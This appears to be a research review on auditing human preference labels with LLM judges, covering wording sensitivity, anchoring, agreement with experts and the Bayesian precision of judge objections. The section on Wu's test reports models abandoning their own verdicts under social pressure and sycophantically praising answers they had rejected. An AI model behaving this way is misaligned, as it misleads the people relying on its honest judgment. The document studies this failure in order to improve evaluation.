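*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms. Claude Haiku called this unsafe when the policy used the words "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". The paper treats this as a failure because the verdict changed for no good reason. GPT-5.4-mini also changed its verdict, on a borderline marketing email, but the paper doesn't count that as a failure because the policy had become more lenient.

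Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) ran five judges three times on the same items. The table shows how often two identical runs gave different scores.

| Judge | News summaries, scored 1 to 5 | Medical answers, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
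| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% |

The effect of rewording a judge's instructions is the variation beyond what repeating the same instructions produces. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured this effect for 25 judges on 880 items by comparing each judge's agreement with itself after rewording and after a plain repeat. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with ordered grades and by no more than 0.057 on the others.

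Li and colleagues ran a smaller test that included JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. JEV changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests, but it changed 4 of 48 when the researchers paraphrased the rubric. No other judge they tested changed more. With so few items, the true rate at which paraphrasing changes JEV's verdicts could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%.

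Running the same prompt many times doesn't remove the effect of its wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges answered each of ten questions 20 times under each of two prompts, and on several questions the majority verdict depended on the prompt. However, one of the prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

### Changing the output format

Li and colleagues also asked JEV the same 48 questions as a choice between two labels, as a yes-or-no question and as a two-level score. Its probabilities differed by an average of 0.055 between the choice and yes-or-no formats, and by 0.015 between the choice and score formats. Only one verdict, a close one, changed between the choice and yes-or-no formats. The format may therefore matter more to an auditor who acts only on objections above a certain probability than to one who uses only the verdict.

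In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92%) after switching to a structured format that put the reasoning first. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the format, the instruction to reason, and random variation.

A yes-or-no format can also turn a correct judgment into the wrong verdict. Under one HealthBench criterion, an answer passes only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that the answer failed, but then marked the criterion as met. An auditor who asks "Is this label wrong?" risks the same confusion, because "yes" means that the judge disagrees with the label. Asking the judge to name the better answer avoids this.

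Allowing ties changes the number of objections even if the judge's assessments stay the same. In the earlier example of 200 pairs where neither answer was better, a judge that had to pick a winner disagreed with about 100 labels by chance. If it could declare a tie and did so on all 200, it would raise no objections. But it might also declare ties on difficult pairs that do have a better answer, and so miss labeling errors.

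### Should the judge see the human label?

An auditor can ask for a blind verdict by giving the judge the two answers and the guideline but not the label. A program then compares the judge's choice with the label. Alternatively, the auditor can show the judge the label and ask, "Is this label correct?"

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) comes closest to testing the difference. In it, GPT-4.1 rechecked messages that a weaker model had sorted into three classes, and human labels provided the correct answers. Of 222 messages that the weaker model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 classified 48 correctly when it wasn't shown the wrong label and 25 when it was. When the researchers attached false labels to 219 messages that the weaker model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

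Showing GPT-4.1 the wrong label therefore roughly halved the number of errors it corrected. The labels here came from a model and applied to single messages, so the effect may be larger or smaller for human preference labels.

Showing the judge the label could also prevent some false flags, but the remaining objections wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. The judge in the first invented example caught 85 of 100 errors and raised 135 false flags. Suppose that seeing the labels made it withdraw 40% of its correct objections and 40% of its false flags. It would then catch 51 errors and raise 81 false flags. Its agreement with the labels would rise from 78% to about 87%, but flag precision would stay at 39% and missed errors would increase from 15 to 49.

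Whether a judge follows the label it is shown can depend on the prompt. With the baseline prompt in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), false labels had almost no effect on the verdicts. With another prompt, some judges moved towards the false labels, and Qwen2.5-7B did so almost every time. A company that wants to show labels to a judge should therefore test its own prompt with deliberately false labels.

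Showing the judge the human label could help in two ways. A judge asked whether a label is correct may accept either choice on a close pair, which would reduce false flags, but a tie option can reduce them without revealing the label. The rater may also have written a justification containing facts the judge lacks. The auditor can show the judge this justification in a separate call, after recording the blind verdict, and keep both results.

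### Wu's test of fifteen judges

In the experiment described earlier, most people didn't object when Wu swapped their choices. Wu also tested whether fifteen language models would stand by their own. The models came from eight providers and included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each chose the better answer in 200 HH-RLHF pairs and explained why. Wu then continued the conversation in one of three ways, with the model's earlier reply still visible to it:

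- Calm misattribution: Wu told the model that it had preferred the answer it had actually rejected, and asked it to elaborate.
- Social pressure: Wu named the model's choice correctly, but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider.
- Control: Wu named the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the misattribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 chose an answer for its practical steps and called the other one repetitive. Wu then told the model it had preferred the other answer, and it praised that answer as direct and called its original choice a confusing tangent.

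Social pressure had a much larger effect, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% across thirteen models. Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with misattribution. Most of these models could therefore tell which answer they had chosen, but abandoned it when someone disagreed.

Wu repeated the misattribution test, this time having the models give only the letter of their choice, without reasoning. Four of the fifteen models accepted the misattribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its chosen letter was still in the conversation. Six models still rejected nearly every misattribution, and one accepted fewer than before. Wu concludes that some models had detected the error mainly by checking it against their written reasons, while others could compare the original answers again.

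The models also accepted misattribution more often when their preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the human label and weak if it didn't. In an audit, a weak preference would be an objection to the label, so these models gave up objections more easily than agreements. Some of those objections were probably wrong, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

These results apply only partly to audits that show the judge someone else's label. Wu's models had already given a verdict, whereas a judge that sees the label in its first prompt has made no earlier choice, so the rates for calm misattribution are weak evidence about this kind of audit. The pressure result is more relevant when an auditor gets a blind verdict and then asks in the same conversation, "The rater chose the other answer. Are you sure?" But 91.4% is probably too high for this question, because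 Wu's message included an argument for the other answer and an instruction to reconsider.

An auditor who wants a second opinion can start a new conversation that contains neither the label nor the first verdict. Li and colleagues did this when they had a stronger judge recheck JEV's uncertain verdicts. They note that showing the stronger judge JEV's verdict would have given it more information but made its errors depend on JEV's.

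### When the rater and the judge follow different guidelines

Even a blind judge can disagree with a correct label if its instructions differ from the rater's. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes repeated items from a list and keeps the rest in order, and receives two working answers. Answer A is an eight-line loop with comments that explain each step. Answer B is a single line without comments.

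| | Rater's guideline | Judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | The code must work | The code must work |
| Second criterion | A beginner should be able to follow the comments | The simplest solution is best |
| Better answer | A | B |

Under their different guidelines, the rater correctly chooses A and the judge correctly chooses B. Overriding the label would replace the company's rule with the auditor's. If the judge had the rater's guideline and followed it, it would choose A and have no objection. But if answer A's loop missed the last item in the list, B would be better under both guidelines, so a label that favoured A would be wrong and the judge would be right to object.

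Published evaluations contain similar mismatches. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers used SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at once and scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. One later study gave its judge a three-point scale and added spelling, punctuation and word choice to the criteria. Another didn't define fluency. Some of the disagreement between these judges and the human raters may therefore come from the different instructions.

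Giving the judge the rater's guideline doesn't help with cases that the guideline leaves open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai law exam in which three examiners and three language models agreed on which citation a candidate had left out. One examiner graded the omission strictly, two graded it leniently, and the models gave a grade in between. The exam regulations were consistent with both strict and lenient grading.

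A company could ask a model to clarify such a guideline, but the model may choose an interpretation that the raters didn't share. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria that caused the most disagreement among their five judges. On the news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

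Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous criteria, then resolving the ambiguity with the original instructions or a small set of human labels. When many objections in an audit concern the same rule, the auditor has reason to ask whoever wrote the rule what it means before changing any labels.

### Counting objections that survive rewording

An auditor can write three versions of the prompt from the rater's guideline, have a person check that they mean the same thing, and keep only the objections that occur under all three. The benefit depends on how many of the judge's verdicts change with the wording.

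The table uses the earlier example of a judge that is right 85% of the time on 1,000 pairs. It assumes that the wording affects the verdict on only some pairs, and that on those pairs each version of the instructions is equally likely to favour either answer, independently of the other versions. If the wording affects 10% of pairs, two versions will disagree on 5% of all pairs. If it affects 30%, they will disagree on 15%.

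| Pairs affected by wording | Objections kept | False flags | Errors caught | Errors missed | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 30% | Any under one prompt | 135 | 85 | 15 | 39% |
| 10% | Only those under all three | 101 | 81 | 19 | 45% |
| 30% | Only those under all three | 34 | 74 | 26 | 69% |

For a judge that is sensitive to wording, using three prompts removes most of the false flags but misses 11 more errors. For the more stable judge, it removes just a quarter of the false flags and misses only 4 more errors. JEV's verdicts changed on about 8% of paraphrases, which is closer to the more stable case.

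The auditor needs to rerun only the 220 pairs on which the judge objected under the first prompt, so the test takes at most 440 extra calls. Reversing the order of the answers in one of the reruns also checks for position bias. Repeating the original prompt on a sample shows how many objections would have disappeared by chance.

An objection the judge raises under all three prompts can still be wrong. If all three leave out the rule about comments, the judge may object every time to the rater's correct choice of answer A.

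## How closely do judges agree with human experts?

A judge can raise the same objection however the order and wording change and still be wrong, so a company also needs to know how the judge's verdicts compare with those of human experts. Judges became popular because *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

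### Who the experts were and how the ties counted

The experts were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than average crowd workers. They compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions on subjects from role-play to mathematics. Many must have judged answers outside their own field.

They could also call a tie, and the researchers counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if swapping the answers' order changed it. The headline figure excludes all ties.

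| | GPT-4 with a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First question, ties included | 66% | 63% |
| First question, both chose a winner | 85% | 81% |
| Second question, ties included | 66% | 67% |
| Second question, both chose a winner | 85% | 82% |

Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons. On the first question, GPT-4 and a person chose opposite answers in about 10% of all comparisons, and two people did so in about 13%.

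The measure of agreement also favours GPT-4. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but if GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people. A judge that usually sides with the majority will therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another. On the first question, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote 85% of the time, and an individual person agreed with it 90% of the time. This comparison favours the person, because their own vote counts towards the majority.

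Average agreement also depends on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better. If both answers in an audit come from similar models, agreement is likely to be near 70%.

### Agreement with specialists

*PRBench* (2025) tested judges on 101 professional tasks. Two experts and each judge marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each item of a rubric. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon, Reichart and Dror collected ten datasets that several people had labelled. In one of them, four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers.

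The table compares judges with people on the same items. In the last column, r is a correlation, for tasks with numerical scores.

| Task | People | Judge | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks | 2 experts | o4-mini | κ = 0.603 | κ = 0.589 |
| Professional tasks | 2 experts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | κ = 0.535 | κ = 0.589 |
| Emotional support | 4 experts | GPT-4o | 63% | 69% |
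| Chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | GPT-4o | 68% | 66% |
| News summaries | 3 experts | GPT-4o | r = 0.54 | r = 0.74 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 trained annotators | Gemini 1.5 Pro | r = 0.73 | r = 0.77 |

On the professional tasks, o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages from Calderon and colleagues measure the judge's agreement with the majority vote but people's agreement with one another in pairs, which tends to make the judge look better by comparison. GPT-4o's shortfall on emotional support is therefore probably larger than six points.

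Results for a whole field can hide large differences within it. When Calderon and colleagues split the emotional-support ratings into ten qualities, all six of their models could replace an expert in rating sensitivity, but none could for four of the other qualities. The models struggled most with qualities that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. On skin lesions, the models did well on colour but poorly on aspects of shape, such as asymmetry.

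### Does a judge behave like one more human?

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers to questions, many about technical or company documents. Each model scored each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Three trained annotators with relevant expertise did the same task, and their average kappa with one another was 0.801.

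The test has two steps. A judge's scores must first have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 models passed. Correlation alone isn't enough, because a judge that scored every answer too low could still rank the answers correctly. Han and colleagues therefore put each judge in a group with the three annotators and calculated:

z = (judge's average κ with the people − people's average κ with one another) / standard deviation of the people's κ values

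A judge counted as "human-like" if its z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

| Judge | Average κ with the annotators | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 | −0.44 | Human-like |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | −1.55 | Failed |
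| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.720 | −1.85 | Failed |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.005 | −54.74 | Failed |

The boundary between passing and failing is uncertain. The standard deviation comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators. If the limit had been 1.96, a common choice in statistics, 33 models would have passed instead of 27.

Han and colleagues offer two explanations for super-consistent judges: they may find the correct answer more reliably than any one person, or they may ignore subtleties that cause people to disagree. Agreement rates can't show which is true. Suppose three annotators choose between two options, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree 82% of the time. A judge that was always right would agree with each annotator 90% of the time, but one that always matched the majority vote would score higher, at 91%,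 even though the majority is wrong on about 3% of items.

Even a judge that matches a human expert is a weak basis for overriding labels, because correct labels usually far outnumber wrong ones. If the rater and the judge are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, the judge is right in only half of the cases where they disagree.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues ask whether a company would do at least as well with the judge as with another annotator, once it takes the judge's lower cost into account. Their test works as follows:

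1. At least three people and the judge label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. The researcher counts the items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, then the items on which the person's share is at least as high as the judge's. Equal shares count for both.
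4. A significance test checks whether the judge's total falls short of the person's by less than an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. If so, the judge "wins" against that person. The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

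In an invented example with 100 items, the judge and an expert match the other people equally well on 70, the judge does better on 12, and the expert does better on 18. The judge's total is 82 and the expert's is 88, a shortfall of 6 points. Given chance variation, the true shortfall could plausibly be as large as 15 points. That is less than the 20 points allowed for experts, so the judge wins even though the expert did better on more items. It would not win with the smaller allowance for crowd workers.

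Whether a judge passes therefore depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05. A pass at 0.2 means the judge is good enough for its price. That may be all a company needs when hiring annotators, but it is weaker support for letting the judge overrule an expert.

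On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the 2023 claim. GPT-4o matched the majority vote on 68% of those comparisons, but with its best prompt it won against only 40% of the people on average. The test on MT-Bench covered only 120 comparisons with about two people each, so setting one person aside often left just one other to compare with. The 2023 result concerned GPT-4 and used many more votes, so this test doesn't refute it.

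Preference datasets often can't meet the test's requirements, because hundreds of raters may label only a few pairs each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement changes, repeating this many times with different samples of items. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.50 for the human labels alone, it must be reliably above 0.45 when the judge's labels are included.

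The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used the best of several prompts. Some of that increase may be luck, since each extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task.

### Why agreement varies by task

Agreement is highest when the judge can check an answer against something the auditor supplies. In *Judge's Verdict*, every judge had a reference answer, and half of the models passed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 judged answers to ten maths questions in both orders without a reference answer, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. The count fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference.

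One question asked for the total price of 5 books at $20, 3 at $30 and 2 at $45. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when the researchers asked it separately. When it judged two answers, $115 and $295, it worked out the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295. The $295 answer seems to have misled it. Judges in 2026 are much better at arithmetic, but the same risk remains when a judge has to derive an answer near the limit of its ability.

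A specific rubric also helps, because the judge and the expert are then answering the same question, but applying it still takes judgment. The experts in *PRBench* had a list of items to check and still reached a kappa of only 0.589, compared with 0.801 for the annotators who had reference answers.

Some disagreement comes from experts and models using the rating scale differently. The experts who rated news summaries gave 89% of them the top score for factual consistency, while most of the models gave that score to about 30%. None of the six models passed the alternative annotator test on these summaries at first. Two did after Calderon and colleagues added four labelled examples to the prompt. The examples probably taught those two models how these experts used the scale, rather than anything about summaries.

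Where experts differ, no judge can agree with all of them. If two experts choose opposite answers on 30% of pairs, a judge can agree with both on the other 70% but with only one on the rest, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 85%.

Most preference labels have neither a reference answer nor a detailed rubric, so the MT-Bench results are a better guide to auditing them than those in *Judge's Verdict*.

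### Is agreement the right yardstick?

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted judges too quickly, relying on convergent validity. In measurement theory, a new measure has convergent validity if its results match those of an established one. The comparison is worthless if the established measure is faulty.

Research gives reasons to doubt the human ratings that judges are compared with. A review of twenty years of studies on generated text found that researchers defined the same criterion in different ways, or not at all, and often gave annotators vague instructions. Other research found that when people are uncertain about their labels, a judge's correlation with those labels can look better than it should.

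The problem is worse for an audit, because the company would test the judge against the same labels it is checking for errors. Random errors in those labels lower every judge's agreement, but systematic errors, such as a preference for padded responses, can raise the agreement of a judge that makes the same errors.

An average can also hide errors that all go in one direction, as when the judge of merge conflicts was too strict. The news summaries are an example of the opposite error. Mistral 7B scored highest of the six models on the measure that Calderon and colleagues recommend for comparing judges, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Its advantage came from factual consistency, where it gave the top score about as often as the experts did. Such a judge can agree with people on most summaries but miss many of the few bad ones. Calderon and colleagues recommend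 testing each quality separately and giving rare labels more weight.

Agreement also means less if the experts have seen the model's verdict. When a person disagreed with GPT-4 in the 2023 study, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. People were willing to change their choice in 34% of these cases. Counting changes at that rate would raise an initial agreement of 66% to about 78%, with no change in the judge's verdicts.

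Defenders of measuring judges against people reply that many tasks have no better standard. Omar and colleagues point out that no answer key can settle which of two answers people will prefer, so human judgment has to define the correct label. They don't expect perfect agreement from people or judges. But if people agree clearly more often than chance, their labels contain a shared signal that a useful judge should preserve. The researchers recommend their test for accepting or rejecting judges only when people's agreement is at least 0.2. In simulations with known correct labels, this test was better than earlier ones at accepting judges that were more accurate than the people and rejecting less accurate ones.

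The people in the 2023 study also called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of the cases where they had disagreed with it, so disagreement doesn't always mean the judge was wrong. But a reasonable judgment isn't necessarily the better one, and people kept their original choice in more than half of the cases where they called GPT-4's judgment reasonable.

These replies are convincing where human errors are mostly random, since a judge that matches people's shared judgment will then usually be close to the truth. They don't address the objection about shared bias, because annotators' errors in the simulations were random and didn't come from a common preference for confident or lengthy answers. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and propose testing each group separately.

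A company can avoid much of the circularity by testing the judge on a separate set of pairs labeled by at least three specialists. The specialists should not see any model's verdict, and they should have enough time and the right sources to check the facts. If the judge agrees with the specialists less often than with the ordinary raters, it may be repeating the raters' mistakes.

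## When a judge disagrees with a label, which of them is right?

A judge's agreement with specialists shows how accurate it is on average. How often it is right when it disagrees with a label also depends on how many of the labels are wrong.

### The same judge on clean and noisy labels

Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, h the share of wrong labels that the judge objects to, and f its false-flag rate. Out of all the labels, the judge correctly flags a share e × h and wrongly flags a share (1 − e) × f. Bayes' rule then gives:

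flag precision = (e × h) / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

Suppose a judge flags 75% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. If 20% of the labels are wrong, its flag precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.16), or 48%. If only 5% are wrong, it is 0.0375 / (0.0375 + 0.19), or 16%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 labels.

| Wrong labels before the audit | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Flag precision | Wrong labels after overriding every objection |
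|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 375 | 1,900 | 16% | 2,025 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,500 | 1,600 | 48% | 2,100 |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,250 | 1,400 | 62% | 2,150 |

Replacing every label the judge disagrees with removes more than a quarter of the errors from the noisiest dataset but quadruples them in the cleanest. With this judge, doing so reduces errors only if more than about 21% of the labels are wrong.

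When the rater and the judge disagree, exactly one of them has picked the better answer, so whichever is more accurate overall must be right in most of their disagreements.

A judge's objections can help reviewers choose which labels to check, even when most of those objections are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong, a reviewer finds an error in about one in six of the labels the judge flags, compared with one in 20 labels picked at random.

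### Blind rulings on 163 disputed items

Li and colleagues had people label disputed items again to test whether the judges or the original labels were right. They used 400 pairs from RewardBench, 350 from JudgeBench and 240 items from HaluEval, in which a judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. JEV, GPT-6 Astra or both disagreed with the benchmark's label on 163 of the 990 items.

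One member of the research team ruled on all 163, plus 20 control items on which both judges had matched the label. The reviewer didn't see the labels or the judges' verdicts, and could check references and run code but not use a language model. The table shows the final rulings on two of the benchmarks, as judge right / label right / undecided.

| Who objected to the label | HaluEval | JudgeBench |
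|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 24 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 10 |
| Only GPT-6 Astra | 4 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 7 |
| Only JEV | 0 / 4 / 0 | 0 / 56 / 4 |

GPT-6 Astra was right in 28 of its 32 objections on HaluEval but only 2 of its 24 on JudgeBench, largely because HaluEval had more wrong labels. At least 28 of its 240 labels were wrong (12%), while the review overturned only 2 of the 350 JudgeBench labels. Both judges correctly disputed 24 of the HaluEval labels, and these disagreements had counted as the judges' mistakes until the labels were corrected. In 23 of the 24 cases, an answer that the evidence supported had been labeled unsupported.

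The evidence rests mainly on one reviewer, who knew the study's purpose. Li and colleagues had planned a second human review but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. They used its answers only to find rulings to recheck, and one of the paper's authors settled the 39 items where the model and the reviewer disagreed. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.81 on HaluEval and 0.74 on JudgeBench, but only 0.29 on RewardBench, which is the closest of the three to ordinary preference labels.

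### Where newer judges have improved

Li and colleagues also compared 17 judges on larger samples from the same benchmarks. The table shows how often ten of these judges matched the supplied labels.

| Judge | RewardBench | HaluEval | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 86.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 86.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
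| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.4% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.5% | 84.2% | 66.9% |

GPT-6 Astra was 21.4 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out a solution, but only 1.6 points more accurate on RewardBench. If 10% of the labels in an audit were wrong, using the newer judge would raise flag precision (the share of flagged labels that are actually wrong) from 22% to about 60% on pairs like JudgeBench's, but only from 53% to 58% on pairs like RewardBench's.

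Part of the plateau may come from wrong labels, since a judge that correctly disagrees with one is marked as mistaken. On the 311 items where at least ten of 13 other judges disagreed with the label, GPT-6 Astra and JEV each matched only 9.6% of the labels, and Li and colleagues consider many of those labels questionable. After they reviewed 240 HaluEval items and corrected the labels, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on those items rose from 86.7% to 98.3%.

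### Disputes over facts

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) studied four datasets whose labels record whether a text is consistent with its source. The judge was an ensemble of four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, each run with four prompts. Two of the paper's authors then separately relabeled the items where the ensemble and the label disagreed, without seeing either answer, and discussed any they had labeled differently.

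In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016. The text was "She is the nominee in 2016", and its label was "inconsistent". With 98% confidence, the ensemble classified the text as consistent, and the experts agreed.

The table covers 160 items from each dataset. Flag precision is the share of labels the experts found wrong divided by the share the ensemble disputed.

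| Dataset | Labels disputed | Labels found wrong | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Precision was highest on the dataset with the most label errors and lowest on the one with the fewest, as Bayes' rule would suggest. Across all four datasets, the label was right in slightly more than half of the disputes, but when the ensemble's confidence was above 95%, over two-thirds of its flags were correct. Its models are weak by current standards, so a newer judge would probably wrongly flag fewer labels.

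The adjudicators in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* sided with the models more often. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked summaries for invented facts, and two of the authors reviewed 41 conflicts with the labels in QAGS-C and 100 in SummEval. The table shows how many of these conflicts they decided in the models' favor.

| Who objected to the label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
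| Both models | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| Only Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 8 (75%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Only GPT-5 Mini | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

When they disagreed with a label, Gemini usually claimed that the summary contained an invented fact, while GPT-5 Mini usually claimed that it didn't. Across both datasets, the adjudicators upheld 72 of the 78 objections in which a judge claimed there was an invented fact (92%), but only 28 of the 63 in which a judge claimed there was none (44%). An auditor could therefore learn more by tracking precision separately for each kind of objection than by calculating a single figure per judge.

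These adjudicators saw the original label and the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. The tie-breaking rule also favoured the models. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the original label, both models and both adjudicators each counted as one vote, so the label was always overturned if both models had disagreed with it. The blind studies are therefore better evidence of how often a judge is right.

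### Disputes over preferences

Most of this research concerns facts that a reviewer can check against a source. A preference label may instead reflect a legitimate difference of taste, and far fewer studies have asked people to re-judge disputed preferences.

JEV and GPT-6 Astra both contradicted the label on 14 of the 400 RewardBench pairs. In the blind review by Li and colleagues, the final rulings favoured the judges on five of these pairs, the label on four and neither on five. Fourteen pairs are too few to estimate flag precision, but the result is very different from the 24 out of 26 on HaluEval.

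Nahum and colleagues also tested quality ratings, which are closer to preferences. They treated crowdworkers' scores for the relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency of summaries as the original labels, and experts' scores as the standard. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash together differed from the crowdworkers by more than one point out of five, the models were usually closer than the crowdworkers to the experts' scores, even when the models' confidence was low.

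A judge is less likely to be right when it disagrees with a careful rater. Liu and colleagues had preference pairs from their human-verified set relabelled in several ways and reported two agreement rates for each. Language models alone matched the verified labels 75% and 63% of the time, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without language models. If the verified labels are correct, the people would be right in most of their disagreements with the models. If the models and people also made errors independently, the models would be right in about 41% of these disagreements at the first pair of rates and 35% at the second. The people who made the verified labels could consult language models, which may have favoured the models in this comparison.

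Even when several models agree unanimously, people may have no clear preference. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had four people compare 100 pairs of grammar corrections that three language-model judges had already compared. The people reached a consensus on 31 of the 50 pairs where the judges were unanimous, and agreed with the judges on 24 of those 31 (77%). On the 50 pairs where the judges split two to one, the people reached a consensus on 19 and agreed with the judges' majority on 11 of those.

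Training results also provide indirect evidence. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model contradicted 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, and reversing those labels improved the model trained on them. This suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced, but nobody reviewed the pairs to check.

Together, these studies support a judge's objections most strongly when the labels come from untrained crowdworkers or when the question can be checked against a source. They don't show that a judge is usually right when it disagrees with a careful rater about which answer is better.

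### When several judges object together

Judges often make the same mistakes, so an objection raised by several judges is weaker evidence against a label than it would be if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two judges that each err on 8% of pairs would both err on only 0.64% of them.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench. Each matched 91% to 93% of the labels, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that each err 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 4.9% of pairs.

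The next table shows how this would affect a hypothetical audit of 10,000 labels, 500 of them wrong, by judges that are right 92% of the time.

| Objections the auditor counts | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any from one judge | 460 | 760 | 38% |
| Only those from both judges, if errors are independent | 423 | 61 | 87% |
| Only those from both judges, if errors overlap 7.7 times as often | 445 | 468 | 49% |

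The second judge still helps, but an auditor who assumed independence would expect about one false flag in eight and get one in two.

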